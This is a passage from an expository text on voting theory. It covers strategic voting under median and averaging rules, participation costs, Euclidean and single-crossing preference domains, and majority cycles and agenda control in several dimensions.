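The median rule lacks the rectangular property. When all five voters report 95, the outcome stays at 95 if any one of them switches to an honest report, but changes to 30 if all five do.

Other phantom votes do not solve the problem. If the lowest phantom vote is at 0, suppose that everyone wants 100 but reports 0. If one voter deviates, the other four votes and the phantom vote at 0 still make up five of the nine numbers, so the outcome stays at 0. If the lowest phantom vote is at some y above 0, suppose that everyone wants 0 but reports y. If one voter reports 0 instead, at least five of the nine numbers are still y, so the outcome stays at y. With phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the group can therefore spend 20 in equilibrium when all its members want to spend nothing. By Moulin's theorem, this argument covers every rule that is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof.

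Saijo and colleagues prove a stronger result without assuming anonymity. If voters may have any continuous single-peaked preferences and no money changes hands, a securely implementable rule that always selects a single outcome has a dictator, who gets her favourite among the outcomes the rule can select. A securely implementable rule that sometimes accepts more than one outcome will sometimes accept an inefficient one.

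An example is a veto rule, under which the group leaves the status quo only if everyone agrees. If all the members vote against a change they all want, no single member can bring it about by switching their vote. The veto rule passes the test only because it always counts the status quo as acceptable.

Payments can make honesty strictly best under averaging. Suppose each voter's loss, in money, is the squared distance from her peak to the outcome, so that the mean of the true peaks minimises the total loss. If the clerk selects the mean of the reports and charges each voter the total loss of the other four, as calculated from their reports, each voter wants to minimise the whole group's loss, and any false report would move the outcome away from that minimum. Honesty isn't always strictly best under the median rule because a voter who can't affect the outcome has no reason to prefer one report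 to another.

### Voters who are honest when it costs nothing

A small dislike of lying could supply the missing reason. Saporiti (2014), in *Securely Implementable Social Choice Rules with Partially Honest Agents*, assumes that a voter strictly prefers the truth whenever lying doesn't get her a better outcome. Such a partially honest voter would still lie to get a better outcome, but under a strategy-proof rule lying never gets her one, so the truth is her only best report, whatever the others do. If all the voters are partially honest, strategy-proofness alone is therefore enough for secure implementation. At 95, the voter with peak 30 would report 30 because her report makes no difference to the outcome, and the others would report their own peaks for the same reason.

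One such voter is not enough in a group of five. If only the voter at 10 is partially honest, she reports 10, but the other four can stay at 95 because none of them can change the outcome alone. The assumption is also open to doubt. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found that voters who could not affect the result often misreported anyway.

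Another remedy is a rule that voters can manipulate, chosen so that their manipulations lead to the intended outcome. In *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, Nunez and Xefteris describe one such proposal, in which the outcome depends on the average of the reports.

### How strategic voters behave under averaging

If all five voters report honestly under the averaging rule, the outcome is 44. The voter at 30 can lower it to 38 by reporting 0. She must prefer 38, since it lies between her peak and 44.

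If the other four reports add up to T, a voter can move the average anywhere from T/5 to T/5 + 20, and she wants the outcome nearest to her peak. If her peak is below T/5, she should report 0, and if it is above T/5 + 20, she should report 100. Otherwise she can report the number that makes the average equal her peak.

Suppose the voters start with honest reports and take turns to choose their best reply:

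| Peak of the voter who changes her report | New report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 38 |
| 20 | 0 | 34 |
| 10 | 0 | 32 |
| 70 | 100 | 38 |
| 90 | 100 | 40 |

At 40, the three voters who want less already report 0 and the two who want more already report 100, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) prove in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* that best replies under averaging converge to an equilibrium wherever the voters start.

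Renault and Trannoy (2003) showed in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that the equilibrium outcome is also unique. In any equilibrium, every voter whose peak is above the outcome must report 100, because otherwise she could move the outcome closer to her peak by raising her report a little. Likewise, every voter whose peak is below the outcome must report 0. Suppose there were two equilibrium outcomes, y and a higher one, z. Any voter whose peak is above y reports 100 in the first equilibrium, and any voter whose peak is y or lower reports 0 in the second. So no voter reports less in the first equilibrium than in the second, and the average y can't be lower than the average z, which is a contradiction.

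No group of voters can improve on the equilibrium by changing their reports together either, because every voter who wants a higher outcome already reports 100. Averaging therefore has no counterpart to the bad equilibrium at 95.

### Why the equilibrium outcome is a median

The outcome of 40 is the same as under the generalised median rule with phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Renault and Trannoy proved that, with n voters, the equilibrium outcome of averaging is always the median of the n true peaks and the n − 1 numbers 100/n, 200/n, …, 100(n − 1)/n.

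To see why, let y be the equilibrium outcome, and suppose k voters have peaks above y and j voters have their peak at y. The k voters report 100, and those with peaks below y report 0. The j voters may report anything, so y is at least 100k/n and at most 100(k + j)/n.

The numbers at or below y include n − k peaks and the first k phantom votes, which makes n. The numbers at or above y include k + j peaks and the last n − k − j phantom votes, which also makes n. There are 2n − 1 numbers in all, so y is the median.

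Each phantom vote is the average when some voters report 100 and the rest report 0. The proof of Moulin's theorem used extreme reports like these to find a rule's phantom votes, and under averaging voters choose to report the extremes.

Sometimes one voter gets exactly what she wants. If the third voter's peak were 45 instead of 30, the median of the nine numbers would be 45. She would get this outcome by reporting 25, since the two reports of 100 and her 25 add up to 225, and 225/5 = 45.

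The result also holds for rules other than the average. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes a version that Soviet control theorists developed for panels of experts. It covers any continuous rule under which raising any report always raises the outcome and a unanimous report becomes the outcome. The phantom votes are again the outcomes when some voters report the maximum and the others report the minimum.

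A function of the average can produce the ordinary median in equilibrium. Suppose the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the average goes from 0 to 40, from 1 to 99 as the average goes from 40 to 60, and from 99 to 100 as the average goes from 60 to 100. The phantom votes are then 0.5, 1, 99 and 99.5, so the equilibrium outcome is the median peak whenever that peak is between 1 and 99. For our group it is 30. This result depends on voters acting strategically, because if all five were honest, their average of 44 would give an outcome of about 21.

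### Taxes, minorities and the honest average

Renault and Trannoy also allow votes to have different weights. If the voter at 90 has 40 per cent of the weight and the others have 15 per cent each, the voters at 70 and 90 still report 100 and the rest 0, and the outcome is 55. The phantom votes are now the cumulative weights, counted from the highest peak downwards.

Some tax systems work like this. French firms must pay a training tax but can choose which institutions receive it. If there were only two institutions, each firm's vote would be the share of its tax it gives to the first, and its weight would be its share of the total tax. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (2011), Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically support only one institution, which is the extreme voting the theory predicts.

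Renault and Trannoy were originally interested in protecting minorities. If three of five taxpayers want all the money to go to one type of school and two want it all to go to another, the median rule gives the minority nothing, while averaging gives it 40 per cent. More generally, if the minority is the voters with peaks above the median, averaging moves the outcome towards them when their share of the weight, in per cent, is larger than the median peak. In our group, their share is 40 per cent and the median peak is 30. A powerful minority could pull the outcome too far, so Renault and Trannoy suggest a cap on votes. Spain, for example, limits the share of income tax that taxpayers can direct to the Catholic Church.

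In a large electorate with equal weights, the equilibrium outcome is approximately the number y for which y per cent of voters want more than y. This can be some way from the average peak. For example, if 71 per cent of voters have their peak just above 71 and the others want 0, the average peak is about 50 but the equilibrium outcome is about 71. Renault and Trannoy prove that this is nearly the worst case, since strategic voting never moves the outcome of a large electorate by more than about 21. If the average peak is 50, the outcome must be between about 29 and 71, whereas the median could be anywhere. But when the average peak is below 25 or above 75, the equilibrium outcome may be further from it than the median is.

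### The same outcome from two different rules

Whether a rule is manipulable therefore doesn't determine its outcomes. The averaging rule is manipulable, but its equilibrium outcome is 40, which is also the outcome of the strategy-proof median with evenly spaced phantom votes when voters report honestly. An organiser who wants this outcome has to choose between the two rules on other grounds.

Under the median rule with phantom votes, a voter needs to know only her own peak, and the ballots show what people want, but bad equilibria exist. Averaging has no bad equilibria, but a voter must predict whether the outcome will be above or below her peak, and most voters will vote 0 or 100. Renault and Trannoy's basic model assumes that all voters know one another's peaks, although they found that in large electorates the outcome is the same without this knowledge. Saijo and colleagues showed that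 no anonymous and efficient rule can avoid bad equilibria while requiring each voter to know only her own peak.

The organiser also cannot secure 44, the average of the true peaks, by designing a different ballot. Renault and Trannoy point out that the average of the true peaks violates a condition that any rule must meet if some procedure is to produce its outcomes in every Nash equilibrium. Without payments, an organiser who wants that average has to rely on voters not acting strategically.

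### When voting takes effort

The results so far assume that everyone votes. Müller and Clemens Puppe examine what happens when participation has a cost, as at a Friday afternoon faculty meeting to divide a budget between research and teaching. They assume that the members know one another's peaks, that no two peaks are the same, and that those who take part report honestly.

By Müller's theorem, if a rule is strategy-proof, anonymous and responsive, exactly one person takes part in equilibrium, however small the costs are. Anonymity here also means that the rule depends on how many people take part but not on who they are. Responsiveness means that the outcome changes if all the participants' peaks move in the same direction.

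Suppose our group uses the median rule and selects the lower of the two middle peaks when the number of participants is even. If everyone starts by taking part, the group could shrink as follows:

| Peaks of participants | Outcome | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 70, 90 | 30 | 10 leaves |
| 20, 30, 70, 90 | 30 | 90 leaves |
| 20, 30, 70 | 30 | 20 leaves |
| 30, 70 | 30 | 70 leaves |
| 30 | 30 | 10 joins |
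| 10, 30 | 10 | 30 leaves |
| 10 | 10 | None |

Each voter who leaves saves the cost without affecting the outcome. The final outcome is 10, although four of the five voters prefer 20. If the rule selected the higher middle peak instead, the voter at 90 would end up deciding alone.

The general proof uses the fact that responsiveness allows phantom votes only at the two ends. With one participant fewer, the rule therefore selects the rth lowest peak for some fixed r. Number the current participants from lowest peak to highest, and suppose the outcome is the peak of participant j. If participant 1 left, the outcome would be the peak of participant r + 1. She has a reason to stay only if that peak is higher than the current outcome, so j must be less than r + 1. If the participant with the highest peak left, the outcome would be the peak of participant r, so she has a reason to stay only if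 j is greater than r. No whole number lies strictly between r and r + 1, so one of them will leave.

Müller states that the sole participant must have the lowest or highest peak, whatever the costs. This claim is true only if costs are low enough. In the example, if joining were not worth the effort for the voters at 10 and 20, the voter at 30 could remain the only participant.

Responsiveness is also more restrictive than it sounds. It excludes the evenly spaced phantom votes, and Müller shows that full participation can be an equilibrium when a phantom vote lies between the ends. A coin toss between the two middle peaks when the number of participants is even can also encourage participation, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. The voter at 10 now has a reason to attend, because without her the outcome would be 30 or 70 with equal probability.

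Under averaging, every vote affects the outcome. If the voter at 10 abstained while the others kept their equilibrium reports, the outcome would rise from 40 to 50, and if the voter at 70 abstained instead, it would fall to 25. Full participation is therefore an equilibrium if voting costs are small. It need not be the only one, since Rollmann found that when voting is costly, both averaging and the median rule generally have several equilibria, often with different people voting.

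## Euclidean preferences on a line

Under Euclidean preferences, a voter also ranks options on opposite sides of her peak by their distance from it. A voter with peak 30 must prefer 45 to 10, because 45 is 15 away and 10 is 20 away. Single-peakedness alone would allow her to prefer either one.

A profile is Euclidean on a line if we can give every voter i a position v_i and every option a a position x_a, so that

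voter i prefers a to b exactly when |v_i − x_a| < |v_i − x_b|.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this model in 1950 and called it unfolding. If we draw the line on a strip of paper and fold the strip at a voter's position, the options appear in order of their distance from the fold, which is her ranking. A researcher who has only the rankings must unfold them into one line that fits every voter. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, trace the idea back to Hotelling's 1929 model of competing businesses.

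The definition leaves the researcher free to choose the positions. Suppose all voters judge amounts by ratios instead of differences. The voter with peak 30 then prefers 42 to 20, because 42 is 1.4 times 30, whereas 30 is 1.5 times 20. On the percentage scale 20 is closer, so her preferences do not fit that scale. But all the voters' preferences, including hers, fit a line on which each amount is placed at its logarithm. A stronger assumption is that distances on a particular scale, fixed in advance, decide every comparison. Economists call preferences that satisfy this assumption symmetric single-peaked.

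If our five voters' preferences are Euclidean on the percentage scale, their peaks determine how they vote on any pair of numbers. Each voter prefers the option on the same side of the midpoint as her peak. In a vote between 20 and 45, the midpoint is 32.5, so the voter at 30 chooses 20, and 20 wins by 3 votes to 2. Between 30 and 100, the midpoint is 65, so the voters at 70 and 90 both choose 100, whereas single-peakedness alone would have allowed them to choose either option.

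As a voter's ideal point moves along the line, their ranking changes only at midpoints between two options. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs and at most that many different midpoints, so fixed option positions allow at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings without ties. For ten options the maximum is 46, compared with 512 single-peaked rankings. On the thermostat with five settings from 18 to 22 degrees, the ten pairs have only seven different midpoints, so only 8 of the 16 single-peaked rankings are possible.

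### Lining up the voters

Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of options, the preferred option switches at most once along the line. The standard example is income tax. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) describes a moderately rich person who prefers a high tax rate to a lower one. Anyone poorer gains more from redistribution, so they should also prefer the higher rate. If this holds for every pair of rates, lining people up by income gives the required order.

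Every profile that is Euclidean on a line is both single-crossing and single-peaked. It is single-crossing when the voters are ordered by position, because everyone to the left of the midpoint between two options prefers the left one and everyone to the right prefers the right one, so the preference switches at most once. It is also single-peaked. If a voter at position v_i is at distance d from an option, the options she likes at least as much are those from v_i − d to v_i + d. These form an unbroken stretch of the line, so her ranking passes the interval test.

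Neither property implies the other. Single-crossing restricts how voters differ from one another but not the shape of any one voter's preferences, so it allows valleys. An example from Saporiti, retold here with tax rates, shows this:

| | Rich voter | Middle-income voter | Poor voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | low | low | high |
| Middle | medium | high | medium |
| Worst | high | medium | low |

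Going through the voters from left to right, the preference between any two rates switches once, so the profile is single-crossing. But every rate comes last in some voter's ranking, so the profile isn't single-peaked on any axis.

The committee whose majority ranking no member held is an example of the opposite case. Its three members rank the options a b c d, b c d a and c b a d, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. Voter 1 alone prefers a to b, voter 2 alone prefers d to a, and voter 3 alone prefers c to b. A voter who is alone in her view on some pair cannot stand between the other two, because the preference on that pair would then switch twice. No voter can therefore take the middle place, so the profile is not single-crossing and cannot be Euclidean.

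### A median voter who speaks for the majority

When preferences are single-crossing and the number of voters is odd, the majority ranking is the ranking of the voter in the middle of the line. Paul Rothstein published this result in 1991 as the representative voter theorem. According to Saporiti, the part about the winning option had already appeared in work by Kevin Roberts (1977) and Jean-Michel Grandmont (1978).

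To prove this, suppose there are 2k − 1 voters and the middle one, voter k, prefers a to b. The voters at the two ends cannot both prefer b to a, because the preference would then switch twice. So at least one of them prefers a, and everyone between that end and voter k must prefer a too, for the same reason. Counting the end voter and voter k, at least k voters prefer a, which is a majority.

Black's theorem uses the median of the peaks to find only the overall winner, while Rothstein's uses the median of the voters to find the winner of every pairwise vote, so it still gives the right answer when some options drop out. In the tax example, the majority ranks the low rate first, the high rate second and the medium rate last, as the middle-income voter does. This couldn't happen if all preferences were single-peaked, because a majority would then never rank a compromise below both extremes.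 With our five Euclidean voters, we can predict the outcome of any vote between two numbers from the preferences of the voter at 30 alone.

Elkind and colleagues point out that if the number of voters is even, a strict majority prefers a to b exactly when both middle voters do.

### Strategic votes with single-crossing preferences

Rothstein's theorem assumes honest votes. Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, show that this assumption is safe when the group selects the median of the reported peaks, because no voter or coalition can gain by misreporting, whether all options are available or only some. They also describe a procedure in which the members choose a representative from among themselves, who then chooses the policy.

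Saporiti later studied which other rules are strategy-proof when each voter may have any ranking from a maximal single-crossing set. Such a set stops being single-crossing if any other ranking is added. He proved that a rule is anonymous, strategy-proof and unanimous (it selects any option that every voter ranks first) if and only if it is a generalised median rule whose n − 1 phantom votes are all for options that come first in some ranking in the set.

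To see why such rules are safe from strategic voting, suppose the options are ordered so that voters further to the right tend to prefer options further to the right. Let x be the outcome when everyone is honest. Since x is either a real peak or a phantom vote, some ranking R in the set puts x first. Suppose a voter would like to move the outcome to some y on the right of x. She ranks y above x, while R ranks x above y, so she is to the right of R. Her peak cannot be an option t to the left of x, because R ranks x above t, and so must everyone to the right of R. Her peak is therefore to the right of x, and a false report can only leave the median where it is or move it to the left. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers moves in the other direction.

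The argument fails if a phantom vote is placed on an option that nobody could like best. The largest single-crossing set that contains the three tax rankings has a fourth, which puts the high rate first, the low rate second and the medium rate last. None of the four puts the medium rate first. Suppose the clerk adds one phantom vote at medium and one at high. The real peaks are low, low and high, so the median of the five votes is medium, which is the middle-income voter's worst outcome. If she names high instead of low, the median is high, which she prefers.

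If every option comes first in some ranking, the phantom votes can go anywhere, and Saporiti's rules are the same as Moulin's. The rankings are then also single-peaked. Suppose instead that b lies between a and c on the axis, with a on the left, and that one voter ranks b below both. Some other voter ranks b first. The two voters disagree about a and b, so the second must be to the right of the first. They also disagree about b and c, so the second must be to the left of the first, which is a contradiction.

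Saporiti worries that organisers cannot forbid rankings they consider unreasonable. He shows that a voter still cannot gain by submitting a ranking from outside the set, provided the others' rankings come from within it. This is weaker than the result for single-peaked preferences, where a voter cannot gain whatever the others report. Suppose that, under the ordinary median rule, the rich voter names medium and the poor voter names high. The middle-income voter then gets medium if she votes honestly, but can get high, which she prefers, by naming it. The clerk can prevent this by rejecting votes for options that nobody could like best, but she has to know which options these are.

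### Six options that fit no line

A profile can be single-peaked and single-crossing without being Euclidean. Elkind and colleagues show this with three voters and six options, using two comparisons from each voter. The following rankings contain all six comparisons:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | b | d | d |
| 2nd | c | e | e |
| 3rd | d | c | f |
| 4th | e | b | c |
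| 5th | a | a | b |
| 6th | f | f | a |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e, f, and the voters, taken in the order 1, 2, 3, are single-crossing. Only this axis and its mirror image make all three rankings single-peaked. Options a and f must be at the ends because each comes last in some ranking. Voter 3's next-lowest choices, b and then c, must follow a because f occupies the other end. Voter 1's top three, b, c and d, must be consecutive, so d comes next and e after it.

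Suppose the profile were Euclidean, and let each letter also stand for the option's position. Voter 1 prefers e to a, so she is to the right of their midpoint, and she prefers b to c, so she is to the left of theirs. Voter 2 prefers d to c and a to f. Voter 3 prefers f to b and d to e. This gives

(a + e)/2 < v_1 < (b + c)/2,

(c + d)/2 < v_2 < (a + f)/2,

(b + f)/2 < v_3 < (d + e)/2.

If we drop the voters' positions, add the three lines and double the result, we get

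a + b + c + d + e + f < a + b + c + d + e + f,

which is impossible.

The contradiction is easier to picture in terms of distances. The first line implies that b and e are closer together than a and c, the second that a and c are closer together than d and f, and the third that d and f are closer together than b and e. These comparisons form a cycle, as majorities do in Condorcet's example.

Distances on a common line cannot explain all three rankings, but this does not hamper the committee. Voter 2 is still the representative voter, the majority ranking is the same as hers, and the median rule is still safe from strategic voting.

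Coombs knew of such a profile in 1964, with 16 voters and six options. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (Chen and Grottke, 2018) proves that three voters and six options are the fewest possible. With two voters, every single-peaked profile is Euclidean, however many options there are. The paper's algorithm first places the options that each voter ranks at least as high as the other's favourite, with one voter on each side, and then adds the remaining options further out.

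For up to five options, Chen and Grottke had a computer generate all profiles that are single-peaked and single-crossing. They fixed one voter's ranking, since renaming the options doesn't affect whether a profile is Euclidean, and left out profiles in which two voters have the same ranking. With five options there were almost 30,000 profiles, and the computer found positions on the line that fit every one. With three voters and six options, 48 of 4,179 profiles (about 1.1 per cent) were not Euclidean.

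In small groups, then, the Euclidean model is barely more restrictive than the other two properties combined. But the 1.1 per cent is a share of possible profiles, not of real elections, and it could be higher with more voters and options.

### No finite list of forbidden patterns

We can recognise single-peaked profiles by the absence of two patterns. In the first, three voters each rank a different option last among the same three. In the second, two voters rank a, b and c in opposite orders, with b in the middle, and both prefer a fourth option d to b. Option b must then lie between a and c on the axis, and wherever we place d, one of the two voters prefers an option on each side of b to b itself.

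Single-crossing profiles can also be characterized by two forbidden patterns. In the first, each of three voters disagrees with the other two on some pair of options, as in the committee above. In the second, four voters hold all four possible combinations of preferences on two pairs of options.

Chen and colleagues prove that no finite list of this kind exists for Euclidean profiles. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a profile with 2k voters and 4k options that is not Euclidean but becomes Euclidean if any one voter is removed. Suppose there were such a finite list, and let t be the largest number of voters in any of its patterns. The profile with k = t, or k = 2 if t is 1, is not Euclidean, so it must contain a pattern from the list. That pattern involves at most t of the 2k voters, so at least one voter plays no part in it. Removing that voter leaves the pattern intact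 but makes the profile Euclidean, which is a contradiction.

In the six-option example, three voters are enough to complete the contradictory cycle of distances. In the profiles of Chen and colleagues, removing any one voter resolves the contradiction, however many voters there are. Checking small groups of voters separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole electorate is Euclidean.

A computer can still test the whole profile quickly. Once the axis is known, the midpoint rule turns each comparison into a linear inequality, such as v_1 < (b + c)/2. Three voters and six options give 45 inequalities with nine unknown positions. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, either finds positions that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Chen and colleagues cite two algorithms that partly rely on it, one by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne and one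 by Vicki Knoblauch. The running time of both algorithms grows only polynomially with the size of the profile. Real ballots seldom pass such an exact test, so researchers usually look for the positions that fit best.

### More safe rules when distances are known

Restricting preferences leaves fewer kinds of voter who might gain by misreporting, so a strategy-proof rule stays strategy-proof and other rules can become so. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, work out which rules become strategy-proof when every voter's preferences are symmetric on a known scale.

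Suppose our group must spend either all of its surplus on roads or none of it. The clerk asks the voters for their peaks as before. The outcome is 0 if most peaks are 50 or below, and 100 if most are above 50. The peaks 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90 give 0.

With symmetric preferences, nobody can gain by misreporting. A voter with a peak below 50 prefers 0 to 100 because 0 is closer, and the clerk counts her peak in favour of 0. But suppose the third voter's preferences are single-peaked but not symmetric. Her peak is 40, but she prefers 100 to 0 because she thinks underspending is much worse than overspending. The outcome is 0 if she reports her true peak, so she gains by reporting 60, which changes the outcome to 100.

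Moulin's theorem excludes such gaps between outcomes because two voters with the same peak inside a gap may prefer different ends of it. If preferences are symmetric, a voter's peak determines which end they prefer, so gaps are possible. The cutoff for counting a peak in favour of the upper end must then be exactly halfway between the two ends. If the clerk counted all peaks above 40 in favour of 100, a voter with peak 45, who prefers the lower end, would do better to report 35.

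Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that every strategy-proof rule for symmetric preferences is a Moulin median, possibly with gaps. (If the rule is not anonymous, Moulin's min–max formula replaces the median.) No phantom vote may lie inside a gap. When the median falls inside a gap, the rule selects the nearer end. If the median is exactly in the middle, the rule may use the other reports to choose between the ends, but raising a report must never move the outcome from the upper end to the lower one. Otherwise, a voter who wanted the upper end could sometimes get it by lowering her report. All these rules are also group strategy-proof.

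Restricting single-peaked preferences to Euclidean ones adds no rules that are anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof, because efficient rules have no gaps in their range. The averaging rule, which is anonymous and efficient, therefore remains manipulable even if all preferences are symmetric.

The additional rules are useful when some outcomes are impossible. Suppose the smallest road project costs 20 per cent of the surplus, so the group can spend either nothing or between 20 and 100 per cent. The clerk can take the median peak and, if it is below 20, round it to 0 or 20, whichever is nearer. With peaks at 5, 8, 12, 70 and 90, the median is 12 and the outcome is 20. The voter at 12 has no reason to misreport her peak as long as she prefers 20 to 0. If she prefers 0, she can get it by reporting 9.

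The clerk could avoid assuming symmetry by telling the voters which amounts are possible and asking for their favourite among them. Preferences that are single-peaked on the whole axis are still single-peaked on the possible amounts, so taking the median of these answers is strategy-proof by Moulin's theorem. Rounding the median peak is better mainly if the engineers learn which amounts are possible only after the vote, since the clerk can still use the peaks she has collected.

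The clerk must also use the right scale. Suppose the only possible amounts are 10 and 90, and a voter's peak is 40. In percentage points, her peak is closer to 10. But if voters judge amounts by ratios, she prefers 90, which is 2.25 times her peak, to 10, which is a quarter of it. The switch from preferring 10 to preferring 90 should then come at a peak of 30, because 30 is three times 10 and 90 is three times 30. For the ordinary median rule, the clerk needs to know only the order of the options, which is the same on both scales.

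## Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions

Many options differ in more than one way, so a position on a line cannot describe them. Suppose three residents must choose a site for a clinic on open land. Their homes are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), in kilometres east and north of a crossroads, and each wants the clinic as near to home as possible. Their preferences are Euclidean in the plane, where the distance between two points a kilometres apart east to west and b kilometres apart north to south is √(a² + b²) kilometres.

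Here are the distances to three possible sites:

| Site | From (0, 0) | From (4, 0) | From (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 4.27 | 2.5 |

The residents at (4, 0) and (0, 4) prefer (2, 2) to (0, 0). The residents at (0, 0) and (4, 0) prefer (0, 0) to (0, 1.5). The residents at (0, 0) and (0, 4) prefer (0, 1.5) to (2, 2). The three sites form a majority cycle, so Black's theorem does not extend to the plane.

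Proposing more sites doesn't help, because every site in the plane loses to some other site. If a site is not on the segment between two of the three homes, the point on that segment nearest to the site is closer to both residents, so both would vote for it. An unbeaten site would therefore have to lie on all three sides of the triangle that the homes form, which is impossible.

### When an unbeaten point exists

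In a vote between two points, each voter chooses the one on her side of the perpendicular bisector, the line halfway between them. A point x is unbeaten exactly when no line through x has more than half of the voters strictly on one side. If some line does, a majority prefers a point a small enough step from x straight towards that side. Conversely, if another point beats x, its supporters are all on its side of the bisector, so they are also on that side of the parallel line through x.

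Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a point must meet a strict condition to be unbeaten. Suppose the number of voters is odd and at most one of them has her peak at x. Then x is unbeaten if and only if one voter's peak is at x and the other voters can be paired so that the two peaks in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from x.

To see why the pairs are necessary, suppose x is unbeaten. If nobody's peak were at x, we could draw a line through x that misses every peak, and one side would have more than half of the voters because their number is odd. So one voter is at x, and any line that misses the other peaks has half of them on each side. Now turn the line slightly, past one direction in which there are peaks. The side that loses these voters must gain equally many, and they can only come from the opposite direction. (Plott's own theorem covers all preferences with a differentiable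 utility function. The direction that counts is then the one in which a voter's satisfaction rises fastest.)

Suppose two more residents, with homes at (2, 2) and (3, 3), join the three. Seen from (2, 2), the home at (4, 0) is opposite the one at (0, 4), and (0, 0) is opposite (3, 3), so (2, 2) is now unbeaten. It would stay unbeaten if the resident at (3, 3) moved to (10, 10), since she would still be in the same direction from (2, 2). But if she moved to (3, 2), the site (2.2, 1.6) would beat (2, 2) by 3 votes to 2. On a line there are only two directions, so the median voter needs only as many voters on her left as on her right. In the plane, almost any small change in one voter's peak breaks the pairing of opposite voters.

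When the symmetry does hold, majority preference is transitive, as it is on a line. Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved in 1972 that if an odd number of Euclidean voters have such a point x, a majority prefers whichever of two options is nearer to x. The bisector of the two options has x on the nearer option's side. A majority of the voters lie on the parallel line through x or on the side of it away from the bisector, and all of them prefer the nearer option. The voter at x is therefore a representative voter, as the middle voter is when preferences are single-crossing.

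### From any point to any other

Without this symmetry, majority cycles can include any point in the space. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if Euclidean voters in two or more dimensions have no unbeaten point, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other, with each point beating the one before it.

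The three original residents show how this works. Suppose the clinic is planned for (1, 1), and someone who controls the agenda makes seven proposals, each of which faces the winner of the vote before:

| Vote | Site on the table | New proposal | Residents who vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2.9, 2.9) | (4, 0) and (0, 4) |
| 2 | (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, −2.8) | (0, 0) and (4, 0) |
| 3 | (2.9, −2.8) | (−2.8, −2.8) | (0, 0) and (0, 4) |
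| 4 | (−2.8, −2.8) | (6.7, 6.7) | (4, 0) and (0, 4) |
| 5 | (6.7, 6.7) | (6.7, −6.6) | (0, 0) and (4, 0) |
| 6 | (6.7, −6.6) | (−6.6, −6.6) | (0, 0) and (0, 4) |
| 7 | (−6.6, −6.6) | (10.5, 10.5) | (4, 0) and (0, 4) |

Each proposal is almost the reflection of the current site in the line through two of the homes. An exact reflection would be as far from each of those two residents as the current site is, so they both vote for a point slightly nearer to the line. After seven votes the clinic is more than 12 kilometres from every home, although all three residents prefer the original site.

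Each round of three reflections adds nearly 4 kilometres to both coordinates, so the agenda setter can move the site as far out as she likes from any starting point. Once the site is far enough away, she can propose her own favourite site, wherever it is, and all three residents will vote for it because it is nearer to them.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result from Euclidean preferences to any continuous utility functions, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Virtually all points then belong to a single cycle, and whoever sets the agenda can generally make the voting end at almost any of them, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

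The theorem establishes that such an agenda exists, but it doesn't predict that committees' decisions will move around the plane in this way. The example relies on strong assumptions. The agenda setter must know where everybody lives and be free to propose any point, and nobody else may make a proposal. The residents must also vote on each pair of sites without considering later votes. If any resident could propose (1, 1) again at the end, it would win unanimously.

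In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that geometry limits the agenda setter too. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters strictly on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. For the three residents, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with a radius of about 1.17 kilometres.

If y beats x, then y can be at most one diameter of the yolk further from its centre than x is. A majority of voters have ideal points on y's side of the bisector between x and y, so the parallel median line is also on that side. The centre is at most one radius from this median line, so it is at most one radius past the bisector on x's side. Reflecting a centre on x's side across the bisector therefore moves it by at most one diameter. Since y is as far from the centre as x is from the reflected centre, y is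 at most one diameter further from the centre than x is.

The agenda setter therefore needed several votes to move the clinic far from the centre, whereas a single vote can bring it back. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. If Plott's condition holds, the yolk is a single point and no majority will vote to move away from it.

### A 64 per cent majority

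Requiring more than a simple majority makes it harder to beat an option. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that if voters have continuous and convex preferences over a bounded region of m dimensions, some option is always unbeaten when replacing it requires more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. That fraction is two thirds in the plane and 90 per cent in nine dimensions.

Caplin and Nalebuff found conditions under which a rule requiring a 64 per cent majority to defeat an option leaves some option unbeaten, however many dimensions there are. This option is the mean voter's favourite, which for Euclidean preferences is the average of the peaks. The main condition concerns how the peaks are distributed, and it is met if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for a bell curve or for peaks spread evenly over a region without dents or holes.

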